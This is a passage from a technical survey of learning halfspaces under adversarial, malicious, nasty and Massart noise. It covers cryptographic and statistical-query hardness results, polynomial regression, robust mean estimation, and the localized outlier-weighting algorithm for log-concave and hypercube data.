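In both theorems, only the labels are corrupted. Wrong labels did little harm in the Gaussian example, but when the distribution of the points is arbitrary, they are enough to make every efficient learner fail. The problem is at least as hard when an adversary can also replace points.

For nasty noise, hardness follows directly. Take one of the hard distributions, with opt at most η, and let its best halfspace be the true target. A nasty adversary can turn clean examples into examples from this distribution by flipping labels. If an efficient learner then guarantees a clean error of e, its rule disagrees with the corrupted labels on at most a share e + opt of the examples. By Daniely's theorem, this share must be at least 1/2 − 1/d^c, so e must be at least about 1/2 − opt.

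The adversary may use less than its full budget, and the theorem holds for every positive constant value of opt. So for any constant η > 0, no efficient learner can guarantee any constant clean error below 50% on arbitrary distributions. With unlimited time, a learner can guarantee 2% clean error when η = 1%.

For arbitrary distributions, the hardness carries over to malicious noise, even though a malicious adversary cannot remove correct labels. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, call arbitrary labels "similar to malicious noise". The equivalence that Blanc and colleagues proved between malicious and nasty noise implies the hardness in general, and a short direct argument also proves it for the hard distributions.

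Split a hard distribution into the part that the best halfspace labels correctly and the part that it labels wrongly, which has probability opt. Let the correct part alone be the clean distribution D. The malicious adversary then replaces a share opt of the examples with draws from the wrong part, and the learner receives exactly the hard distribution. If its clean error on D is e, its error on the hard distribution is at most (1 − opt)e + opt. This must be at least about 1/2, so

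e ≥ (1/2 − opt)/(1 − opt), up to a term of order 1/d^c.

With opt = 1%, the bound is 49.5%, and smaller values of opt bring it closer to 50%. The unlimited learner's error at η = 1% is about 1%. The argument holds only if the learner must work for every D, because the adversary removes correct labels by choosing a distribution that never contained them. It does not apply if the learner knows, for example, that the clean points are Gaussian.

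### Massart noise allows an error of about η

Efficient learners do much better if every label is more likely to be right than wrong. For random classification noise, algorithms from the 1990s come arbitrarily close to opt on any distribution. In that case, opt equals η because no rule can have a corrupted error below η.

Under Massart noise, opt is the average of the flip probabilities, so it can be far below η. In the ten-point example, where only the labels at 1 and 2 can flip, η is 20% but opt is only 4%. *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) recounts that a polynomial-time algorithm was already known to reach a corrupted error of η + ε on every distribution. Its clean error is at most (η + ε − opt)/(1 − 2η), because disagreeing with the true halfspace at a point raises the probability of mismatching the corrupted label there by at least 1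 − 2η. With η = 10% and opt close to zero, the clean error is at most about 12.5%. Under adversarial label noise at the same rate, no efficient learner can guarantee a clean error as low as 49%.

Efficient algorithms appear unable to close the remaining gap to opt. The first lower bounds ruled out efficient SQ algorithms with error opt + ε, and Diakonikolas and Kane extended this to any error within a polynomial factor of opt. In 2022, Nasser and Tiegel proved that an SQ algorithm needs superpolynomial resources to get error below η, even when opt is tiny and almost all examples are free of noise. This bound matches the error of the known algorithms, which also fit the SQ framework.

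*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if LWE takes subexponential time to solve, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of η, even if opt tends to zero as d grows. The constant makes this bound looser than Nasser and Tiegel's, but the bound also applies to algorithms that inspect individual examples.

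## What stays hard when the data are Gaussian

The hard distributions that Daniely and Tiegel constructed look nothing like real data, so efficient learners might do better when the points follow a simple, known distribution. In the standard test case, the points come from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and an adversary may label them in any way. Efficient learners do much better in this case than on arbitrary data, but how much better depends on the guarantee required.

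### Two ways to be close to the best halfspace

An additive guarantee means the error is at most opt + ε. A multiplicative guarantee means the error is at most C·opt + ε for some constant C, with running time polynomial in 1/ε, so ε can be made negligible with little extra computation.

Suppose a multiplicative learner guarantees an error of about C · opt with C = 3, and an additive learner guarantees at most opt + ε with ε = 5%. At opt = 1%, the multiplicative learner guarantees about 3% and the additive learner only 6%. The additive learner would need ε = 2% to match that. At opt = 20%, the additive learner guarantees 25%, but the multiplicative bound is 60%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Multiplicative guarantees are therefore more useful when a halfspace fits nearly all the data, and additive ones when even the best halfspace makes many mistakes.

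### Polynomial regression

Kalai and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for the additive goal. It fits a polynomial instead of a hyperplane. The algorithm expands each point into all products of its coordinates up to some degree k, then uses linear programming to find the polynomial p that minimises the average of |y − p(x)| over the sample. It labels a new point +1 if p(x) exceeds a threshold t, chosen to minimise mistakes on the sample. As *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) restates the result, the error is at most opt + ε if some polynomial of degree k is within ε of the target halfspace on average. The sample size is polynomial in dᵏ/ε.

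A short calculation shows why this works. Let f be the best halfspace. The difference |y − f(x)| is 2 when f is wrong and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2·opt. If some polynomial is within ε of f on average, the learner's polynomial p has an average |y − p(x)| of at most 2·opt + ε. If the threshold t is chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the rule can be wrong on an example only if t falls between p(x) and y, which happens with probability at most |y − p(x)|/2. The expected error is therefore at most opt + ε/2, and the best threshold does at least as well. Minimising squared differences instead gives only a multiplicative guarantee, as Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer point out in their 2026 preprint *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*.

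The running time is about dᵏ, where k is the degree of the polynomial. Kalai and colleagues showed that a degree of order 1/ε⁴ is enough for Gaussian points. In 2010, Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson lowered this to order 1/ε², the best possible. Pesenti and colleagues give a simpler proof of a bound that is larger only by a factor of log(1/ε), and their proof also covers many classes other than halfspaces.

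The proof first smooths the halfspace, replacing its value at x with its average value at the random points ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·Y, where Y is a fresh Gaussian point and ρ is slightly below 1. This turns the jump at the hyperplane into a steep slope. The proof then expands the smoothed function in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, and drops all terms above degree k. Smoothing multiplies each term of degree j by ρʲ, so the dropped terms are small. For a homogeneous halfspace and ρ = 0.99, smoothing changes the function by 0.09 on average, and dropping the terms above degree 460 adds another 0.01. The total of 0.1 gives an error of at most opt + 5%.

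Polynomials of lower degree can do better than this proof suggests, but fitting them still takes a lot of computation. The best polynomial of degree 3 differs from a homogeneous halfspace by 0.40 on average, which guarantees an error of at most opt + 20%. At d = 100, it has 176,851 coefficients. Reducing the 20% to 10% takes about four times the degree, and a polynomial of degree 12 in the same dimension has about 4 × 10¹⁵ coefficients.

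The learner is improper because it returns a polynomial threshold function rather than a halfspace. A proper algorithm from 2021 has a similar running time, but with a larger power of 1/ε in the exponent.

### Lower bounds that nearly match

For any fixed ε, polynomial regression runs in time polynomial in d, but the exponent grows like 1/ε². *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that a statistical query (SQ) algorithm with error opt + ε needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(1/ε²)). Polynomial regression can be implemented with statistical queries, so it is essentially optimal among SQ algorithms.

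For years, the evidence of hardness was much weaker for algorithms that inspect individual examples. Klivans and Kothari showed in 2014 that learning to error opt + ε takes time d^(Ω(log(1/ε))), assuming sparse parities are hard to learn from noisy labels. Their hard instances can be solved in about that time, so proving a stronger lower bound required a different construction.

Two groups found one independently. From the worst-case lattice assumption that he also used for arbitrary distributions, Tiegel proved that no algorithm reaches opt + ε in time

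d^(1/ε^(2−β)), for any constant β > 0,

up to constants and a factor of log(1/ε) in the exponent. In his hard case ε is about 1/√d, so the bound is nearly exponential in d. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, start from the assumption that LWE takes nearly exponential time. They cover much larger values of ε, up to 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) for any constant c > 0. The running time must then be at least

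d^(Ω(1/(ε√log d)^α)), for any constant α < 2,

until ε gets so small that trying all halfspaces is as fast. Apart from the factor √log d, this matches polynomial regression. Both theorems apply to improper learners.

The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues needs halfspaces whose boundary may miss the origin. Many algorithms handle only homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundary passes through the origin, and this case could have been easier. Huang and Juba (2026) ruled that out over the same range of ε in their April preprint, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*. Tiegel's hard case already contained a good homogeneous halfspace, but he worked out the bound only for ε near 1/√d.

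### From LWE to striped labels

All three proofs start from a continuous form of LWE. The points x are standard Gaussian, s is a hidden unit vector, and each point comes with the number

y′ = s·x + z, reduced modulo T,

where z is a little Gaussian noise and T is a fixed period. Reducing modulo T means adding or subtracting multiples of T until the result lies between 0 and T. The task is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which y′ is uniform between 0 and T and has nothing to do with x. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2022 that this is as hard as ordinary LWE for suitable parameters, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren improved the reduction to allow longer periods.

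Huang and Juba turn each number y′ into a label, +1 if y′ is at most T/2 and −1 otherwise. They don't change the points, which remain exactly Gaussian. If y′ was uniform, the labels are coin tosses and every rule has an error of 50%. If y′ came from s, the labels form alternating positive and negative stripes of width T/2, perpendicular to s and slightly blurred by the noise.

On the striped data, the halfspace sign(s·x) does a little better than chance. To the right of its boundary, where it predicts positive, the stripes alternate, starting with a positive one. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the origin, so each positive stripe holds slightly more points than the negative stripe after it. On the left, where the halfspace predicts negative, the stripes start with a negative one, so it gains the same advantage. In total, its accuracy exceeds 50% by about T/10, so with T = 0.1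 it labels about 51% of the points correctly.

To prove this, Huang and Juba write the stripes as a square wave in t = s·x and expand it in a Fourier series:

(4/π)·[sin(2πt/T) + (1/3)·sin(6πt/T) + (1/5)·sin(10πt/T) + …].

Averaged over the right half of the Gaussian, every term is positive, so keeping only the first gives a valid lower bound. Without noise, the first term supplies about 81% of the advantage. It also survives noise best, because noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by e^(−2π²σ²/T²) and shrinks the faster waves far more. The halfspace therefore agrees with a share of the labels of at least

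1/2 + (T/2π²)·e^(−2π²σ²/T²).

When σ is much smaller than T, the guaranteed advantage is about T/20, half of the true value.

The earlier proof by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren compared two parallel halfspaces with a narrow band between them and showed that at least one must do better than chance. The two boundaries cannot both pass through the origin, so the proof did not cover homogeneous halfspaces.

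Suppose an efficient learner guaranteed an error of opt + 0.5%. On the striped data with T = 0.1, opt is about 49%, so the learner's rule would have an error of at most about 49.5%, compared with 50% on coin-toss labels. As in Daniely's proof, we could tell the two cases apart by measuring the rule's error. 100,000 fresh examples would be enough, because chance fluctuations would then be about 0.16%. With T shrinking as d grows, such a learner would break LWE.

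The stripes also show why polynomial regression needs a degree of order 1/ε² to detect an advantage of order ε. When the wave sin(ωt) is expanded in Hermite polynomials, almost all of its variance is at degrees close to ω². For T = 0.1, the first Fourier term of the stripes has ω of about 63, so most of its variance is between degrees 3,700 and 4,200. Polynomials of much lower degree have almost no correlation with the labels. The required degree grows like 1/T², and the halfspace's advantage is proportional to T, which gives the 1/ε² rate.

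### Corrupted points and a hidden direction

In these constructions the adversary sets only the labels. If it can also replace points, it can shift the mean in a way that no efficient SQ algorithm can detect. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) proved this in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, where the learner has to estimate the unknown mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance after an adversary has removed and added up to a fraction η of the points.

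An adversary who can remove points as well as add them can hide a shift in the mean. Suppose that along some direction v, unknown to the learner, the clean points have mean 0.054 and variance 1. The adversary takes the 1% of points with the largest v-components and reverses the sign of those components. The mean along v is now 0. The squared projections are unchanged, so the second moment is still 1.003 and an outlier filter based on variance detects nothing. A learner who knew v could estimate the mean from the median along v, with an error of only 0.025.

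The error of 0.054 is more than five times η. In general, the top η fraction of a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln(1/η)) standard deviations above the mean, so moving those points shifts the average by order η√log(1/η). An efficient algorithm from 2016 achieves an error of this order in any dimension. With unlimited time, a learner can reduce the error to order η.

The third moment would reveal the mirrored points, because along v it is about −0.26 instead of 0, but an adversary can hide this too. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart construct a distribution A on the line that has exactly the same first m moments as a standard normal, although it differs only slightly from a normal with a shifted mean. They start with the shifted normal density and add a small polynomial to its central part, chosen to cancel the shift's effect on each of the m moments. In d dimensions, the corrupted data follow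 A along a hidden direction v and are standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to it.

An algorithm that compares moments must go up to degree m + 1 to detect any difference, and there are about d^(m+1) moments of that degree. Trying directions at random does not help either, because in high dimension one can choose exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and data with hidden direction v look almost exactly Gaussian along all the others. Each statistical query of moderate accuracy can therefore rule out only a few candidates for v.

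The number m grows slowly as η shrinks, but at least as fast as the fourth root of log(1/η). This is enough to prove that any SQ algorithm with error of order η·(log(1/η))^(1/2−c), for a constant c between 0 and 1/2, needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω((log(1/η))^(c/2))). Efficient SQ algorithms therefore cannot improve on the order η√log(1/η).

In practice, the difference in accuracy is small. The factor √ln(1/η) is 2.1 when 1% of the points are corrupted and 3.7 when one in a million is. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that filters outliers using higher moments. It reaches an error of order η in time d^(O(√log(1/η))), which is polynomial in d for a fixed noise rate.

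The barrier disappears if the adversary can add points but not choose which clean ones to remove, as in Huber's contamination model. A polynomial-time algorithm can then achieve error of order η. Malicious noise fits this description, but nasty noise also lets the adversary choose which clean points to remove. Blanc and colleagues needed an artificial class of rules to separate these two models for a fixed distribution. Here, the models already differ for estimating a Gaussian mean, at least for SQ algorithms.

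How much an error in the estimated mean harms a halfspace learner depends on how the learner uses the mean. In the earlier two-class example, the averaging rule estimates a vector μ of length 2, and an error of 0.054 perpendicular to μ raises the error rate on clean data by less than 0.01 percentage points. The effect is larger when all points come from a single Gaussian centred on the hyperplane, because the average of y·x then has length only 0.8. With 1% of the data corrupted, the same estimation error tilts the hyperplane by about 4 degrees, which gives an error rate of about 2% on clean data.

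The theorem limits only methods that need an accurate estimate of the mean. A learner can avoid this limit by using the labels, for example by focusing on examples near its current hyperplane. Efficient algorithms achieve clean error O(η) on Gaussian data.

### What an efficient learner can still achieve

The LWE bounds do not rule out efficient learning to any fixed additive error. A learner can get within 5% of opt in every dimension in polynomial time, though with a large exponent. The bounds apply only when ε falls below roughly 1/√log d, which decreases slowly as d grows. With natural logarithms and no further constants, this threshold is 0.33 at d = 10,000 and 0.27 at d = 1,000,000. Because the theorems leave the constants unspecified, we cannot use them to calculate the dimension at which a given accuracy becomes infeasible.

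A greater limitation is that opt is close to 1/2 in all the hard cases. Tiegel notes that every known lower bound for Gaussian data has this limitation and that removing it would be very desirable. None of these theorems shows that an efficient learner must do badly on Gaussian data when opt is 1%, or even 20%, whereas on arbitrary distributions such a learner may be no better than chance even when some halfspace fits 99% of the data.

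These lower bounds also don't rule out multiplicative guarantees. When opt = 49%, a guarantee of 1.1·opt allows an error of 53.9%, which is worse than the 50% from tossing a coin. Polynomial-time algorithms achieve C·opt + ε on Gaussian data for a constant C. Huang and Juba say that no multiplicative lower bound is known for learning halfspaces in this setting and that any non-trivial one could be a breakthrough. They do prove one for a related task, checking whether a decision rule treats some group defined by a halfspace unfairly. In that task, the quantity to approximate is exactly zero for coin-toss labels and positive for striped ones, so an algorithm that found even a small fraction of the maximum could distinguish the two.

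Minimising a convex surrogate such as the hinge loss cannot guarantee an error within a constant factor C of opt, even on Gaussian data. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 theorem that no such method can guarantee an error below order opt·√log(1/opt). The extra error is again modest at realistic noise rates, but achieving a constant C takes more than fitting a standard support vector machine to the whole sample.

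## Removing outliers when the data distribution is well behaved

Even on Gaussian data, an efficient learner can do better by fitting a series of convex losses to thinner and thinner slices of the sample than by fitting one to the whole sample. If it also gives less weight to points that lie too far out, its clean error stays within a constant factor of η, even when the adversary replaces both points and labels. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) proved this in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* for homogeneous halfspaces and isotropic log-concave data. "Isotropic" means that the clean points have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, as in a standard Gaussian.

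### How much malicious noise efficient algorithms tolerate

The noise tolerance of an algorithm is the largest η at which it still reaches clean error ε. For halfspaces on arbitrary data, Kearns and Li's general conversion achieves a tolerance of about ε/d, which nobody improved on for many years. Later algorithms tolerated more noise by assuming that the clean points are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, which in high dimension is almost the same as scaling Gaussian points to length 1.

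Kalai and colleagues analysed the averaging rule on such data. As in the Gaussian example, planted points that all lie in the same direction rotate the hyperplane by an angle of order η√d, so the rule tolerates noise of order ε/√d.

Kalai and colleagues then used the fact that independent points on the sphere are nearly perpendicular, with inner products of about 1/√d. The learner can delete any two points whose inner product is much larger than this, which stops the adversary from putting all its points in one place. If the adversary's points have inner products of at most about 1/√d, their average has a length of only about 1/d^(1/4) instead of 1. This raises the tolerance to ε/d^(1/4), up to logarithms.

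In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio analysed outlier removal by variance, which discards the points that lie furthest out in directions of suspiciously high variance. Suppose that after removal the mean of (u·x)² is at most M/d in every direction u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, planted points that make up a fraction η of the sample can then shift the average used to estimate the hyperplane by at most √η·√(M/d). The useful part of that average also shrinks like 1/√d, so d cancels and the hyperplane turns by an angle of order √(ηM). Keeping this angle below ε requires η to be at most about ε²/M. They proved a bound of ε²/log(d/ε) on η.

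The table compares these results, as Awasthi and colleagues list them, at d = 10,000 and ε = 1%. It omits constant factors and uses natural logarithms.

| Method | Clean data | Noise tolerance | Corrupted examples per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li's conversion | Arbitrary | ε/d | 1 |
| Averaging | Uniform on the sphere | ε/√d | 100 |
| Averaging without close pairs | Uniform on the sphere | ε/d^(1/4) | 1,000 |
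| Variance filter | Uniform on the sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) | 7 |
| Variance filter | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) | 0.005 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | ε | 10,000 |
| Upper limit for any algorithm | Arbitrary | ε/(1 + ε) | 9,901 |

The variance filter does worse here than deleting close pairs because its tolerance contains the square of ε. At ε = 1%, it tolerates more noise than that method only when d exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁴. Awasthi and colleagues removed both the dimension and the extra factor of ε from the tolerance. Their entry in the table can exceed the upper limit only because the table omits constants. They prove that the algorithm works whenever η < Cε for some constant C, but the theorem does not specify C. They also note that a variant of Kearns and Li's construction applies to uniform data on the sphere, so a tolerance of order ε is the best possible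 there too.

### Why a single fit is not enough

The algorithm uses a rescaled hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ), with w of length at most 1. The parameter τ is the distance from the hyperplane at which a correctly classified point stops incurring a loss.

On clean data, the true halfspace has positive loss only on points within τ of its hyperplane. About a fraction τ of the data lies that close, so τ must be of order ε to keep the average loss below ε. But a planted point of length √d, placed directly opposite the true normal vector, has a loss of about √d/ε. A fraction η of such points adds η√d/ε to the average loss, which stays below ε only if η is at most ε²/√d. Awasthi and colleagues state this as the limit for a single hinge-loss fit. At d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, this limit is one corrupted example per million, no better than Kearns and Li's bound for arbitrary data.

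A single convex loss also falls short when the adversary can only flip labels and the points are Gaussian. When τ is very large, minimising the hinge loss amounts to the averaging rule. The adversary picks a direction u perpendicular to the true normal vector and flips the labels of the examples with the most negative y(u·x). At η = 1%, these values average −2.67, and the flips turn the hyperplane by 3.9 degrees, which gives a clean error of 2.2%, or 2.2η. At η = 10⁻⁶, the values average −4.95 and the clean error is 3.9η.

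The ratio of clean error to η grows without limit, like √log(1/η), as η shrinks. According to the 2020 theorem that Huang and Juba cite, no other convex surrogate avoids this growth. The growth disappears if the learner only has to handle a part of the sample where the noise rate is a fixed constant, say 5%, because √log(1/η) is then a constant too.

### The algorithm step by step

Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm keeps a current unit vector w and improves it in rounds.

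1. Start from a w that makes an acute angle with the true normal vector.
2. Draw fresh examples. After the first round, keep only those in the band |w·x| < b around the current hyperplane.
3. Find a weight q(x) between 0 and 1 for each point. The weights must average at least 1 − ξ, for a small constant ξ. For every vector v within distance r of w and of length at most 1, the average of q(x)(v·x)² must be at most c(r² + b²), where c is a constant.
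4. Minimise the weighted hinge loss over the same vectors v, with τ proportional to b. Scale the result to length 1 and make it the new w.
5. Shrink b, r and τ by a constant factor and go back to step 2. About log(1/ε) rounds are enough.

Finding a starting vector takes little computation. For a random vector u, either u or −u makes an acute angle with the true normal vector. The learner runs the algorithm from both vectors, aiming only for constant error, and tests the two results on further examples. It then runs the algorithm again from the better result.

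The band helps because each round needs only moderate accuracy inside it, however small the overall error becomes. Suppose the points are Gaussian and the current halfspace misclassifies 4% of them. Its normal vector is then 7.2 degrees from the true one. Most mistakes lie close to the current hyperplane, so a band with b = 0.25 contains 98% of the mistakes but only 20% of the points. The current halfspace therefore misclassifies about 20% of the points inside the band. To halve the overall error to 2%, the next halfspace needs an error of about 9% inside the band.

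The adversary can respond by putting all its points in the band. With η = 0.1%, planted points then make up 0.5% of the band in this round. When the learner goes from 2% error to 1%, the band holds 10% of the clean points, and the planted share is 1%. In general, the planted share is at most of order η/ε in the last round. This share must stay below some constant, so the algorithm tolerates noise proportional to ε.

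The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that gave the older filter its ε² now gives ε. If planted points carry a share p of the weight, they add at most about

p + √p · √(c(r² + b²))/τ

to the average hinge loss in the band. Since b, r and τ shrink together, the factor after √p stays constant from round to round. The learner only needs a constant accuracy in the band, so it is enough that √(η/ε) is below some constant. For the filter on the whole sample, √η had to be below ε. The band would not be enough without the weights, because a planted point could still have a hinge loss of order √d, and the tolerance would be only about ε/√d.

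### How the weights limit planted points

In the same example, let d = 10,000 and let v be a vector 7.2 degrees from w. Over the clean points in the band, v·x has a standard deviation of about 0.19. A planted point of length 100 can also lie in the band if it is almost perpendicular to w, and for the worst choice of v, its v·x is 12.5. If 0.5% of the points in the band are like this, they raise the average of (v·x)² from 0.036 to about 0.8. If the learner allows an average of at most twice the clean value, it must remove about 95% of the planted points' weight.

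The learner does not have to identify the points the adversary planted. If the sample is large enough, a solution exists with high probability, because giving every clean point weight 1 and every planted point weight 0 satisfies all the conditions. The learner will probably find a different solution, in which some planted points keep their full weight. This does no harm, because the conditions limit the projections of those points in every direction that the next halfspace could take. The condition on the average weight ensures that the clean points lose little weight in total.

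Allowing fractional weights makes the search efficient. Choosing which points to discard is a combinatorial problem, like the NP-hard problem of finding the widest margin with outliers. The conditions on q are linear, so the average of two valid sets of weights is also valid. There are infinitely many conditions, one for each v, but the learner does not need to list them. Given candidate weights, it finds the v for which the weighted average of (v·x)² is largest, a calculation much like principal component analysis restricted to vectors near w. If that average is too large, the learner adds the condition for this v and looks for new weights. The procedure takes polynomial time.

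If the adversary can only flip labels, the learner can leave out the weights and still tolerate noise of order ε. The unweighted version fails against malicious noise because the hinge loss of distant planted points can again far exceed that of the clean points.

### Where the shape of the distribution matters

The proof uses concentration, which means that few clean points lie far out in any fixed direction. Concentration keeps (v·x)² small for clean points, so a large value suggests a planted example. It also ensures that two halfspaces at a small angle disagree almost entirely on points near their hyperplanes, so the learner can ignore points outside the band.

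It also uses anti-concentration, meaning that no thin slab holds many clean points. For an isotropic log-concave distribution, a slab of width t holds at most a fraction t of them. Few clean points therefore lie within τ of the true hyperplane, so the true halfspace has a small hinge loss in the band. Without this property, minimising the hinge loss could lead away from the true halfspace even if every example were clean.

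Finally, the band must contain enough clean points. For log-concave data, a thin slab around the origin has probability at least a constant times its width, so the planted points cannot outnumber the clean ones until b gets close to η.

### Nasty noise and smaller samples

In 2021, Shen proved that the same algorithm also tolerates nasty noise of order ε if the learner can request a fresh sample in each of its roughly log(1/ε) rounds. Most earlier work on nasty noise gives the learner a single batch. A 2018 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart works with one batch and also learns more complex classifiers than halfspaces, but it tolerates only noise of order ε^c for some c > 1.

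Shen left open whether one batch is enough for a tolerance of order ε with an optimal sample size. The theorem by Blanc and Valiant on adversaries that see the data probably implies that one batch is enough for this tolerance, but it doesn't settle whether the sample size can be optimal. It lets a learner treat a contaminated batch as independent draws from one corrupted distribution and split them into as many fresh samples as it needs. The theorem applies to finite domains, so the learner would first have to round the coordinates.

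Shen also reduced the number of examples needed. By his account, the original analysis needs about d³ examples, a later one about d², and his about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, the first two are 10¹² and 10⁸, ignoring any dependence on ε, and the last is 10⁶ at ε = 1%. Learning from clean data already takes about d/ε examples, so Shen's bound is close to the best possible. The algorithm is essentially unchanged, and the improvement comes from the analysis. The proof must show that the clean points in the band satisfy the variance conditions in all directions at once. Shen does this by bounding the eigenvalues of a single random matrix, whereas the original proof used a general bound based on a quantity related to the VC dimension.

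The algorithm needs fewer labels than points, because it can ignore the labels of points outside the band. Halving ε adds only one round, so the number of labels grows with log(1/ε), while the number of points grows with 1/ε. This matters when unlabelled data are easy to collect but people have to assign the labels.

For label noise alone, the constant factor can be reduced almost to 1. Awasthi and colleagues report that in 2015 Daniely combined the band method with polynomial regression to achieve an error of (1 + μ)·opt + ε in polynomial time, for any fixed μ > 0, when the points are uniform on the sphere. The lower bounds for Gaussian data do not rule out such multiplicative guarantees.

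### Data with only two values per coordinate

Many data sets consist of yes-or-no features. The simplest model for them is the uniform distribution on the hypercube, where each of the d coordinates is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. These points have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and few lie far out in any fixed direction, but anti-concentration fails. If w = (1, 0, …, 0), then w·x is always +1 or −1, so a band with b < 1 is empty. If w = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, half the points lie exactly on the hyperplane, so every band around it holds at least half the data.

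Polynomial regression works on the hypercube, but its running time is about d^(1/ε²). A 2008 algorithm by O'Donnell and Servedio takes time exponential in a power of 1/ε. A 2014 algorithm based on matching the correlations between labels and coordinates is faster but still does not run in polynomial time. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, November 2025 preprint) gave the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

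The algorithm relies on a known fact about halfspaces on the hypercube. Sort the coordinates by the absolute size of their weights, and choose a number k. Then one of the following holds:

- **Sparse case.** A halfspace that uses only the k largest coordinates gives almost the same labels.
- **Structured case.** After removing fewer than k of the largest coordinates, no remaining weight dominates the others.

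In the structured case, the remaining coordinates contribute a sum of many small independent terms. This sum is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so anti-concentration holds for this part of the halfspace.

The learner first has to find the k coordinates with the largest weights. It computes the average of y·xᵢ for every coordinate i and picks the k coordinates whose averages have the largest absolute values. On clean data, this absolute value equals the coordinate's influence, which is the probability that reversing xᵢ changes the label. Coordinates with larger weights have larger influence. If the label is the majority of x₁, x₂ and x₃, for example, the average is 1/2 for these three and 0 for all others. Corrupting a fraction η of the examples moves each average by at most 2η. The learner may therefore confuse two coordinates with almost the same influence, but swapping their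 weights changes few labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that these mix-ups add at most 4ηk to the error in total.

In the sparse case, only k coordinates matter, so a small sample is enough. If η is much smaller than 1/k, this sample probably contains no example that contradicts the sparse halfspace, and linear programming then finds a good rule.

In the structured case, the learner begins with the large weights. It treats the sum over the small weights as Gaussian noise, which makes the probability of a positive label an S-shaped function of the sum over the large weights. This is a generalised linear model, of which logistic regression is the best-known example. A small sample is again enough, and it probably contains no corrupted examples. Exact weights for a halfspace on the hypercube can be as large as 2^(d log d), up to a constant in the exponent, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues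 developed a fitting method whose running time grows only polynomially with the logarithm of the largest weight.

The learner then drops the points whose labels the large weights already determine, because their hinge losses could be huge, and finds the small weights by minimising the hinge loss on the rest. Which case applies and how many weights are large are unknown, so the learner tries every possibility and keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on further examples.

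Most of this also works if the adversary can replace points. The averages of y·xᵢ still move by at most 2η, and the small samples still probably contain no corrupted examples. The hinge-loss step is more vulnerable, because the adversary can plant points that line up along the small weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add a filter to that step. It removes at most a fraction 4η of the sample, and afterwards the average of (v·x)² is at most eight times its clean value in every direction v.

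### What exponents of 1/25 and 1/49 mean

The guaranteed error is O(opt^(1/25)) + ε under label noise and O(η^(1/49)) + ε under nasty noise. Such small exponents make the bounds very weak. The table sets the hidden constants to 1 and ignores ε.

| Noise rate | Bound for label noise | Bound for nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 91% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 58% | 75% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 40% | 63% |
| 10⁻²⁵ | 10% | 31% |
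| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 1% | 10% |

The label-noise bound falls below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, only when opt is less than 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the nasty-noise bound does so only when η is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

At such low noise rates, a learner could usually ignore the noise. Linear programming needs about d/ε examples and works if none of them is mislabeled, so it can reach an error of about d·opt. The new bound is better only if the dimension d exceeds opt^(−24/25), which is more than 16 million when opt is small enough for the bound to fall below 50%.

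The exponent arises because the small samples must contain no corrupted examples. The learner needs k to be about 1/ε⁸, and it can fit the large weights only if η·k³ is small, so η must be below about ε²⁵. At ε = 10%, k is already at least 100 million. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say it may be possible to improve the exponent 1/25. They also say a filter using higher moments would bring the exponent for nasty noise close to 1/25, but its running time would be of order d^(4r) if it bounds moments up to order 2r. For now, the result's value is theoretical. It shows that an efficient learner can have an error bound that does not depend on d, even where anti-concentration fails.

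### If the assumption about the data is false

None of these guarantees holds if the clean data don't follow the assumed distribution. The hardness results of Daniely and Tiegel imply that no efficient algorithm could have such guarantees for every distribution. The band algorithm can also fail in ways that are easier to picture.

Clean data may vary more than the learner's assumptions allow. Suppose that the far-out points in the earlier example, 0.5% of the band, are a small group of genuine cases, such as customers with unusual accounts, rather than planted points. The learner still removes about 95% of their weight, and the final rule may misclassify the whole group. If the group is too large, no weights satisfy all the conditions, which at least shows that the assumed distribution is wrong or the assumed noise rate is too low.

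Too many clean points may lie close to the true hyperplane, as on the hypercube. The true halfspace then has a large hinge loss, and no outlier filter can fix this, because the points that cause it are clean and not far from the rest of the data.

The band algorithm also fails when a wide gap separates the classes, because a thin band around the hyperplane may then contain almost nothing but planted points. Awasthi and colleagues say that such problems are typically easier and might need separate treatment.

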